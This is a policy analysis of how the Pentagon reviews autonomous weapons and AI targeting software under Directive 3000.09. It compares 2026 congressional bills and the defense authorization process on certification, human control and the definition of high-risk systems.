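# Options for Congress on independent oversight and certification of high-risk military AI

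## How the Pentagon reviews AI weapons today

The United States military uses artificial intelligence in weapons and in software that helps its staffs decide what to attack. Before the Pentagon fields a new AI weapon, meaning it gives the weapon to military units for real use, engineers test it, lawyers review it and, in some cases, three senior officials must approve it. No law requires anyone outside the Pentagon to consent. Members of Congress have proposed requiring certification, a formal finding by a named authority that a system meets stated requirements, before the military may field it. How much certification would add depends on what the current reviews cover and how easily the Pentagon can change them.

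Most of the rules are in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023 with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Many official documents from 2026 call the Department of Defense the "Department of War". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) treats the newer name as a secondary designation under an executive order of September 2025.

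### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon that needs no further input to fire counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has picked. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a munition that searches an area for any tank of that model selects its own targets, however narrow its programming.

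Decision-support systems provide information or recommendations, such as a list of proposed targets, but do not fire weapons, and a person formally makes the decision. The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which appears to put most of this software outside it. But the directive also counts cueing and prioritizing targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the same algorithm could fall under the policy when a contractor builds it into a weapon and outside it when it runs on a server at headquarters.

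In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire both by autonomous weapons and by troops acting on AI targeting recommendations. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

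Pentagon officials have at times described the policy as stricter than it is. A department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such rule, as Horowitz (2025) had pointed out a year earlier in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service reads this to mean that a person must judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 US government white paper, the right level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. A bill that used the same phrase would leave the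 same flexibility.

### The senior review, step by step

Testing and legal review apply to every weapon under the directive. The senior review is an additional step for autonomous weapons that no earlier approval covers, and four kinds of weapon are exempt from it:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, and that target only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
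- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or mines. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) noted that it also does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has had an active role in the use of armed drones.

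The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended use. A weapon whose software could select targets unaided needs no senior approval if the Pentagon intends to use it only against targets an operator has picked. The directive leaves it to the military departments and defense agencies to submit the systems that require approval, so the organization that owns a weapon first decides whether it is exempt. Pentagon acquisition guidance is supposed to require these organizations to document any exemption they claim. Combatant commanders, who run operations in the field, must get senior approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

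A weapon that does need review must get its first approval before formal development begins. In the largest programs, that phase starts at an acquisition decision called Milestone B; in others, it starts after the preliminary design review. Three officials must approve: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At this stage they mostly judge the design and plans. They verify that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, or will otherwise break off or request more input from the operator. They check how the design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also confirm that test plans exist and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

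The second approval comes before fielding. The policy under secretary and the vice chairman sign again, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, whose office oversees what the Pentagon buys, signs in place of the research under secretary. Before they sign, testing must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Operators need adequate training and an interface they can readily understand. Somebody must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the use of the weapon that could cause failures, and the final legal review must be complete.

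Neither list contains a numerical standard. The directive's stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It assigns the research under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but sets none itself.

The Autonomous Weapon System Working Group supports the three officials at both approvals. Its members represent the under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, several Joint Staff offices and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test director), who oversees realistic testing of weapons and reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. When a military department asks, the group advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval and what problems the review may raise, but it cannot block anything. All members must be federal employees or active-duty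 service members, so outside academics and contractors cannot serve.

A later change to the weapon can require new tests, a new senior review, or both. After initial operational testing, any change must be tested enough to confirm that critical safety features still work. The operational test director can order additional tests when a change creates a new "operating state", roughly a new condition the system can be in. A change in how the system moves between states may require repeating operational tests on the whole weapon. The Congressional Research Service cites machine learning as one possible cause of such changes.

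A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those officials approved. The directive offers no measure of "substantially", so a weapon that receives small updates every few weeks could pass tests at each step and become very different from the approved version before anyone concluded that it needed fresh approval.

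The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need." Only the four officials who would otherwise decide whether to approve the weapon can request a waiver. The directive sets no criteria for urgency and no expiry date for waivers. As worded, the waiver covers only the senior review, because the general duties to test the weapon and review its legality appear elsewhere in the directive.

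### Legal review and the two kinds of testing

The legal review determines whether the United States may lawfully acquire and use the weapon. Lawyers examine whether it is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war, which among other things requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants. Semi-autonomous weapons and modifications to weapons also need this review. A favorable legal opinion is not evidence that the weapon works, because a guidance system can be lawful in its intended use and still misidentify trucks in fog.

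The military departments carry out both developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its design requirements while engineers are still building it. The under secretary of defense for research and engineering oversees this testing and uses the results to assess the risk of failure. Operational testing comes later and puts the system through missions under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts.

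The operational test director sets standards for operational testing and evaluates whether the weapons the office oversees have met them. But the director approves test plans only for major acquisition programs and others the Pentagon has designated for oversight. A cheap drone that a service buys through a fast-track route may be neither. The directive still requires realistic testing of the drone, but the service that wants it may be the only body that approves the test plan.

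### Which duties are law

Nearly all of these review requirements are set by Pentagon policy rather than statute. A deputy secretary signed the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and a deputy secretary can replace it without a vote in Congress. The legal reviews rest on other Pentagon directives. Congress created the post of operational test director by statute in 1983, but the director's duties toward autonomous weapons come from Directive 3000.09. A statute binds the Secretary until Congress amends or repeals it, and no presidential memorandum can rescind it.

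National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, lasted less than twenty months. President Biden signed it in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. It emphasized the protection of human rights, civil liberties and privacy, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC. The 2024 policy also provided for an "independent reviewing authority", a check by someone other than a system's developers. On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in a single sentence of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and it gave the Pentagon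 and the intelligence community 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review, but it names no independent reviewer.

Congress has so far used legislation mainly to find out what the Pentagon does under the directive and to set up new bodies inside the department. It has done so through the defense authorization act, the yearly law that sets defense policy and is named for its fiscal year. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces how each act built on the one before.

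| Provision | What the Pentagon must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251, 2024 act | Tell the defense committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain it | Within 30 days of the change |
| Section 1066, 2025 act | Report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Yearly through December 31, 2029 |
| Section 1061, 2026 act | Notify the committees of any waiver under the directive, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver |
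| Section 1533, 2026 act | Form a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, then assess major AI systems | Team by June 1, 2026; framework by June 1, 2027; assessments by January 1, 2028 |
| Section 1535, 2026 act | Form an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare policy on advanced AI | Committee by April 1, 2026; report by January 31, 2027 |

The notices on changes and waivers can reach Congress after the fact, and neither they nor the yearly report stops a weapon from going into use. The notices also depend on the directive's terms. If a revision exempted a whole class of weapons, the Pentagon would have to report the revision, but it would no longer need waivers for that class, and Congress would get no further notices about it under section 1061. The Pentagon also need not tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected, a smaller gap that Basumallik and colleagues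 found and suggest closing with an amendment.

The public learns less about these reviews than the committees do. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes repeated attempts to learn whether any autonomous weapon had been reviewed. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still found the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the policy. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the senior review is strict or a formality, so any argument for or against replacing it has to be based on its design.

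Section 1533 comes closest to a general review of military AI, and it covers decision-support software that the directive leaves out. The chief digital and AI officer leads the team, whose framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, security and compliance with ethical principles. Congress set no level of performance that a model must reach. It also defined a "major" system as one with at least 500 users in the department each year, and excluded systems still in research or testing. A targeting tool used by forty specialists could therefore fall outside the mandatory assessment. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems, in highly consequential uses, may have few users.

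The AI Futures Steering Committee looks further ahead, to advanced AI up to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most kinds of mental work. Its report must include a strategy for oversight and for keeping human decision-making in place. The Deputy Secretary, who grants waivers, and the Vice Chairman, who approves weapons, co-chair it. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required only one meeting every three months. As of June 30, 2026, no public information showed whether the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

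### The directive in 2026

The policy is now changing. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in February and March, after the company rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. Once vendors give up their own limits, only the law and the Pentagon's policy remain, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policy.

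President Trump's June memorandum gave the Secretary 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review of the directive every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. Press coverage since mid-August has not mentioned a new text, but one may exist. The 2023 version is the latest confirmed, and anyone drafting a bill should check with the defense committees, which the Pentagon must notify of any change, before citing a paragraph number. Because the directive could change after any yearly review, a statute that simply requires compliance with "Directive 3000.09" would require compliance with whatever text the Pentagon adopts next.

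Either the revised directive or a statute would also have to assign weapons-review duties to Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The command would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters with "service-like authorities". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of October 1, 2027 for its initial operations. A new combatant command needs authorization by statute, but the officials in charge wrote that without legislation the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The 2023 directive applies to every combatant command, but it assigns the duties to test weapons and submit them for senior approval to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. That list does not include a new command that develops and buys its own weapons.

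## What members of Congress proposed in 2026

Six Democratic senators proposed five bills in 2026 that would write limits on military AI into law so that the Pentagon could not change them on its own. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) on March 17, and Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on June 2. On June 8, Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), known as the HALO Act, and Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S. 4707). Mark Kelly of Arizona worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia on the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The Senate Armed Services Committee had Kelly's text by June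 10, when it finished its draft of the annual defense authorization act.

None of the five bills creates an independent board or gives a decision to any other outside expert body. Gillibrand would have Congress approve some weapons, and Coons and Reed would let congressional committees object to one kind. Every other decision stays with the Secretary of Defense or a subordinate.

| Bill | Who decides | What is blocked until then | Independent of the buyer? |
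|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, March 17 | No approver for ordinary cases; only the Secretary can waive the ban | Lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human judgment and supervision | No |
| Gillibrand, June 2: high-consequence AI | An official the Secretary picks, at under secretary or vice chairman level or above | Use in real operations | No |
| Gillibrand: weapons exempt from her ban | The Secretary | Development, purchase, fielding and use | No |
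| Gillibrand: all other autonomous weapons | Congress, by joint resolution | Fielding | Yes |
| Kelly, by June 10 | The operational test director | Fielding of weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision | Partly: the director does not buy weapons but works for the Secretary |
| Schiff, June 8 | Three senior officials jointly | Formal development, then fielding | No: one of the three oversees purchasing |
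| Coons and Reed, June 8 | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Prototyping or formal development, then fielding | No: the under secretary also supervises technology development |

### Leaving approval with senior officials

Schiff's bill would turn most of the Pentagon's current procedure into law. The same officials who now approve autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 would approve them at the same two points, but the bill would change what they must find, mainly about human control. Instead of "appropriate levels" of human judgment, it would require a design that lets a "designated commander" exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. The bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Under a literal reading, that could be a four-star general who knows nothing about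 a particular strike. The clause would establish who is accountable for a mistake, but might not give control to anyone close enough to the strike to prevent it.

Schiff would also have the operational test director approve operational test plans for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons generally, whereas now a military service can end up approving the test plans for its own cheap drones. The duty to test would apply however a service buys the weapon.

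The act would also require a review of weapons already in service. It would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the Secretary would then have another 180 days to tell Congress whether each existing system complies. If the Secretary cannot confirm that a system complies, the military must "immediately cease all use" of it. Yet the same paragraph calls for the Secretary to provide any justification for "continued use" while engineers fix the problem, and a separate twice-yearly report covers noncompliant systems still in use. Commanders would not know whether to switch the system off. Anyone reusing this clause would need to choose between a shutdown and a grace period.

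Coons and Reed's proposal would require fewer officials to sign off on a system than the Pentagon requires today. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering alone would verify the system before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding, after consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretaries for policy and acquisition would no longer have a vote. Excluding the acquisition under secretary removes the official closest to the purchase from the decision, but the research under secretary supervises the Pentagon's technology development and prototyping, and would sometimes judge projects that the same office had promoted.

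In other respects, the Coons-Reed review goes further than the directive. It begins at the prototype stage and covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, although its exceptions make it unclear which capabilities are included. It sorts systems into two levels of risk but requires the same verification for both. The operational test director would have to ensure that each system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, however the military bought it. But the director would not sign the verification. If a weapon tested badly and the under secretary verified it anyway, the director would have no clear way to stop the military from fielding it, despite having a statutory duty to ensure that it works.

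Slotkin's bill is the shortest and sets up no approval procedure. It bars the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or to monitor people in the United States without an individual legal basis, and from employing lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The Secretary may personally waive the rule on lethal force for up to a year at a time, and must tell Congress within five days of doing so.

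Slotkin's office described a stricter rule than the bill contains. Its press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), says the bill would ban the Pentagon from "firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization". But the bill uses the directive's flexible word "appropriate", which does not require a person to authorize each strike. The bill also adds the word "supervision", which could require more, perhaps that someone watch and be able to intervene, but it does not define the word.

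### Giving the decision to the test director

Kelly's bill comes closest to independent certification within the military. It would forbid the Pentagon to field an autonomous weapon capable of operating without human supervision unless the operational test director, who neither buys nor builds weapons, certifies it. In each review, an independent "red team" would play the enemy and try to jam, spoof or manipulate the weapon.

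The director would have to certify that the weapon has passed tests of security, safety and reliability against the department's own standards, including new tests after significant software updates. The director would also have to certify that the weapon allows for "ultimate human responsibility", which Kelly defines partly as a commander's or operator's ability to supervise the weapon, intervene or end its use of force.

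That second condition requires that people be able to supervise or intervene only "when appropriate given system design", which is a large qualification. A contractor could build a drone that keeps hunting after it loses its radio link, when nobody can call it back, and argue that the drone's design makes intervention inappropriate. The director might reject that argument, and the bill would allow the director to withhold the certificate. But a drafter who wanted to guarantee human control would have to remove the qualification or specify when it applies.

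Schiff's bill directly addresses the lost radio link. It would prohibit an uncrewed weapon that loses communications from selecting and engaging targets that an authorized operator has not already picked. Engineers can test a design against this rule, which would outlaw some of the weapons that Kelly's proposal would let the director certify. Adding the rule to Kelly's proposal would give the director something much more definite to check.

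### Making Congress decide

Only Gillibrand proposed a general ban on autonomous weapons. Her bill would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using them unless they fall into a few categories, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship from incoming attack. The Secretary would still have to certify that an exempt weapon meets a list of conditions, and send that certification to Congress at least 30 days before fielding.

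A second track covers "high-consequence" AI, which includes software that recommends targets for lethal operations. A senior official would have to find in writing that such a system meets a list of requirements before the military uses it in real operations. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice. Because autonomous weapons also count as high-consequence AI, a ship's defensive gun could need both this written finding and the Secretary's certification, with two notices on different schedules. Combining the tracks would reduce paperwork while keeping the same safeguards.

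The Secretary would have to ask Congress to approve any autonomous weapon outside the exceptions. In a classified annex to the request, the Secretary would explain why weapons under closer human control cannot do the job. The request would also include a legal opinion from the Pentagon's general counsel and a plan to prevent, among other things, "flash wars", conflicts that automated systems escalate before people can intervene. The military could field the weapon only if Congress enacted a joint resolution of approval, which both chambers must pass and the President must ordinarily sign. Approval would expire after three years.

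Gillibrand proposed a fast track for this vote. A member must introduce the resolution within 30 days of the Secretary's request. If the committee has not acted after 20 days, the resolution goes to the chamber's calendar. In the Senate, senators cannot filibuster the motion to take it up, debate lasts at most 10 hours, and amendments are not allowed. The proposal gives the House no equivalent motion, so House leaders could leave the resolution on the calendar indefinitely.

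The required wording of the resolution creates another problem. Fielding requires a resolution "specifically naming the system and the authorized mission set". But the fast track applies only to a resolution with fixed text, which identifies the weapon only by the date of the Secretary's request, so a resolution that names the weapon would not qualify. The fixed text also approves only "operational deployment", although the ban covers development and purchase. These problems are easy to fix, but the current wording could leave the Pentagon with no clear way to get permission.

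Coons and Reed give Congress a smaller role, in an exception for weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The Secretary could use such a weapon after completing the review, finding the weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and notifying the congressional defense committees (armed services and appropriations in both chambers). Any one of these committees could block the weapon by objecting within 30 days, if the Constitution allows a committee such a veto. If Congress does nothing, the weapon could go ahead, whereas Gillibrand's ban would continue.

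### Copying the Pentagon's rules into law

All five bills draw on Pentagon policy, but they differ in how much control the Pentagon would keep over the policies they use. Slotkin's bill would require uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow Directive 3000.09 "dated January 25, 2023". If the Pentagon replaced the directive, it would still have to follow the 2023 version, including its weak points.

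In his bill, Schiff also defines the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI and its 2022 strategy for responsible AI as they stood on January 1, 2025. He would require the Secretary to publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect, but he doesn't specify whether contractors should then follow the revision or the earlier version.

Coons and Reed take the opposite approach with the Pentagon directives on acquisition and the law of war. They cite each directive "or successor directive", so the Pentagon could change the content of the legal review without Congress amending the statute. Kelly gives the department similar discretion, because the director would measure reliability against whatever standards the department has. Gillibrand writes most of her conditions into the bill, which makes them harder to weaken, but Congress would have to pass another law to correct one that turned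 out badly.

If a bill cites a document as it stood on a specific date, a Secretary cannot weaken the rule by revising the document. Adding the word "successor" to the citation lets technical details change without further action by Congress. Drafters could combine the two approaches by writing the approval procedure and minimum conditions into the statute and leaving cybersecurity standards, which become outdated quickly, to successor documents.

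### What supporters and critics argue

The sponsors mostly argue that the Pentagon is adopting AI faster than Congress is regulating it. At a hearing, Slotkin told Pentagon officials, "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law," according to a report carried by Newswav. She blamed both parties in Congress, not the Pentagon. Her bill opens by calling for the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI, and her office presented the bill's limits as part of winning a race with China.

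Schiff was already drafting legislation in March, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) quotes him on an "urgent need for guardrails". A statute would bind the Pentagon regardless of which company it chose or what contract terms that company accepted.

The Pentagon responded that it already behaves as Slotkin's bill would require. Newswav quotes a defense official saying the department does not want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". This is an argument that the law is unnecessary, and it includes no example of a useful weapon the bill would prevent. "Human involvement" is also vague, since it covers even a person who switches on a weapon and walks away. Even if current practice is sound, the Pentagon can change it, which is why the sponsors want a statute.

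Others objected that Congress was settling for too little. In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, was still calling for "robust guardrails" in the authorization act. Arms Control Today found the domestic surveillance protections in the Senate committee's text less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. The Coons-Reed bill, on which the committee based that text, makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI to the extent practicable. That aim probably helped the bill win Republican votes, but it also means that officials would review weapons under a law that directs them to use more of the technology.

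### How the ideas entered the authorization act

Congress could include the provisions of any of these bills in the defense authorization act instead of passing the bill separately. Before the Senate committee met, Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that she expected her proposal to be in the act's base text, the committee's starting draft. She took this as a sign of bipartisan agreement.

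The committee instead built mainly on the bill from Coons and Reed, its senior Democrat. Arms Control Today reported that the Republican majority accepted the bill's language into the base text. The committee also took substantial parts of Kelly's bill. The Coons-Reed bill covers Slotkin's three subjects with its own prohibitions on nuclear launch decisions, domestic monitoring and lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons.

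Two sections of the Senate bill, S. 4784, contain most of this material. Section 1647 has the same heading as Coons and Reed's main provision, according to Bill Sponsor, a website that republishes legislation. Section 1653, "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense", is on the same subject as Kelly's bill. The committee took the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", several design requirements and a central record of failures and near misses from Kelly.

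Kelly's most important idea, that no weapon may be fielded without a certificate from the operational test director, may not have been included. Arms Control Today does not mention this rule. It describes a text that writes the Pentagon's existing review into law and makes the director responsible for ensuring that systems work. The Pentagon's budget request would also cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

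The House Armed Services Committee's version would leave much more to the Pentagon than the Senate text. It would direct the department to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues, but the department would decide how strict the new policy will be. An early committee draft contains an "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems" and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. These appear to have become sections 1524 and 1502 of the House bill, H.R. 8800. The House version is broader in one respect, because lawmakers worried about AI-generated target lists wanted to extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

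Both versions then ran into trouble on the floor. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records the main votes:

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | House committee approves H.R. 8800 | 44–12 |
| June 10 | Senate committee approves its bill | 18–9 |
| June 30 | House votes on terms for debating H.R. 8800 | Fails, 198–224 |
| July 14 | Senate votes on limiting debate over whether to take up S. 4784 | Fails, 50–46; 60 votes needed |
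| July 21 | House adopts new terms for debate | 214–211 |
| July 22 | House passes H.R. 8800 | 216–212 |

These votes are weak evidence of members' views on autonomous weapons. The House terms made 320 amendments eligible for a vote and attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. In the Senate, supporters tried again with a motion on July 27, which LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists as the latest step. Negotiators from the two chambers based their compromise on the bill the House had passed and the one the Senate committee had reported.

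### The negotiated text of December 8

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise on December 8 in the names of its chairman, Roger Wicker, and Reed. It is not yet known whether Senate sections 1647 and 1653 or House sections 1502 and 1524 survived. The committee's announcement links to the text but does not list which provisions the negotiators kept. The compromise was still a bill on that date, and would become law only if both chambers passed it and the President signed it or Congress overrode a veto.

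The House version of the compromise, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), addresses testing in its opening titles, on procurement and research. Section 212 concerns the operational test director's deputies and the availability of annual reports, and section 218 concerns an alternative testing route for certain programs. No heading in these titles mentions certifying autonomous weapons. That is weak evidence that the negotiators dropped the idea, because both chambers had placed their AI provisions much later in their bills, among the sections on cyberspace. A drafter should check the cyberspace sections of the enacted law, and then the joint explanatory statement, where negotiators usually explain what they did with each chamber's proposals.

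If section 1647 became law as Coons and Reed wrote it, a new certification law would have to amend a statute that already puts an under secretary in control of reviews. If only the House's policy update became law, Congress would still be starting from a directive that the Pentagon writes for itself. An independent board would be a new proposal in either case.

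## Deciding which systems need certification

A certification law has to define "high-risk" before it names a certifier. Military units can receive a system outside the definition without a certificate, however strict the tests are. The 2026 proposals define the term in four ways: by how much a system does without a person, by how much harm its failure could cause, by what the military uses it for, and by how much it influences a decision to use force.

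Two hypothetical examples help compare ways of deciding which systems need certification. System A is a small attack drone. A crew launches it toward an area several kilometers wide, where its software searches for enemy vehicles and attacks those it recognizes without human approval. An operator can watch and call off an attack while the radio link works, but the drone continues searching and attacking if the link fails. System B is software at a headquarters and does not fire weapons. It combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals into a ranked list of proposed targets, and an officer approves or rejects each one.

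Two more ordinary systems are useful for comparison. One is a ship's missile defense, which shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it. The other is a logistics model that orders the fuel and spare parts it predicts units will need.

### Four definitions

Kelly's bill uses autonomy as its test, covering weapons that can choose and attack targets after activation "without further intervention by a human operator". System A fits this description, but System B does not because it attacks nothing. The bill requires a certificate only for a smaller group, weapons "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision". The maker of System A could argue that it falls outside this group because an operator normally supervises it. But System A probably does need a certificate, because the bill refers to what a weapon is capable of, and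 System A can attack unsupervised once the link drops. The bill would also apply general design rules to "artificial intelligence capability", so System B would have to meet some requirements but would not need a certificate.

If Congress based certification on autonomy, engineers could usually tell from a system's design whether it needed a certificate, without predicting how much harm a failure would do. However, autonomy is a poor guide to harm. The rule would cover a drone that rams other small drones over empty sea but not software that proposes a thousand targets a day.

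Coons and Reed sort systems by the consequences of failure. A weapon is Level 1 if its failure would pose "little to no risk to human life or safety" and Level 2 if the risk would be "moderate to high". System A is clearly Level 2. AI that is not a weapon is Level 2 if it uses personal or medical data that federal privacy rules protect, or if its failure would "severely affect" the Pentagon's ability to perform "the designated mission of the artificial intelligence capability". This test does not mention human life, and a program that schedules dental appointments could be Level 2 because it handles medical records. System B would probably have to qualify under the mission test, which is nearly circular because the failure of almost any tool severely affects the job it does.

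The levels also matter less than they seem to, since systems at both levels get the same review. Level 2 adds only a privacy assessment, which applies to AI capabilities and not to weapons. A drafter who wanted the levels to determine which systems need a certificate would have to add that rule. In principle, potential harm seems the most sensible basis for requiring certification, because its purpose is to prevent harm. In practice, someone has to estimate that harm before anyone has tested the system, and under this bill the Secretary makes that estimate.

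Gillibrand's bill defines "high-consequence" applications by listing uses, which include autonomous weapons, some cyber operations, and AI used "in support of lethal targeting decisions, including intelligence fusion or target recommendation". The list covers System B without requiring a judgment about how autonomous it is or how badly it might fail. A catch-all at the end lets the Secretary add any category whose malfunction or misuse would create a material risk of death, "major mission failure" or similar harm.

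The definitions in Gillibrand's bill give "mission-critical logistics and sustainment" as an example of a high-consequence use, but the list of categories that the Secretary must designate omits it. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026) does not mention logistics either, so the logistics model would probably need approval only if the Secretary chose to add it.

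Section 1524 of the House bill covers AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The provision's examples include planning, target development and weaponeering (choosing a munition for a target). It also covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

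The House provision does not create a certificate. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which summarizes an early draft, describes an update of Pentagon policy that must set "risk-informed requirements" for approval, testing and human involvement. A certification law could borrow the provision's wording but would need to narrow it. The word "materially" limits only "influence", so the wording also covers systems that support a decision in a trivial way, such as an AI weather forecast used in deciding whether to launch an air strike.

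The table applies each definition to the four systems. For the House provision, "yes" means only that the Pentagon's new policy would have to address the system.

| System | Autonomy (Kelly) | Consequence (Coons-Reed) | Listed use (Gillibrand) | Influence (House section 1524) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, attack drone | Probably yes: it can attack with nobody supervising | Yes, at Level 2 | Yes, and her ban on autonomous weapons also covers it | Yes, as an autonomous weapon |
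| System B, target nomination | No certificate | Unclear: the exemption for systems "that are not weapon systems" may release it | Yes | Yes |
| Ship's missile defense | Probably no: a sailor supervises it | No: exempt | Yes, and the Secretary must also certify it | Yes, as an autonomous weapon |
| Logistics model | No certificate | Unclear, for the same reason as System B | Only if the Secretary adds it | Perhaps, if "support" includes supplying an attack |

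All four definitions probably cover System A. They differ most on System B, the kind of system the Pentagon says it used at scale in 2026.

### The exemptions in the Coons-Reed bill

The Coons and Reed bill exempts ten categories of systems from the under secretary's review. The bill's duties to monitor a weapon and to keep a way of switching it off would not apply to exempt systems either. The operational test director would not have to make sure that these systems work, because that duty covers only systems under the bill's general policy. The separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply.

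Some of the exemptions are harmless. Machines do not choose the targets of unguided bombs or of munitions that an operator steers by hand. There is also a good argument for exempting missile defense, because a crew may have only seconds to react, the targets are objects, and navies have used such weapons for decades.

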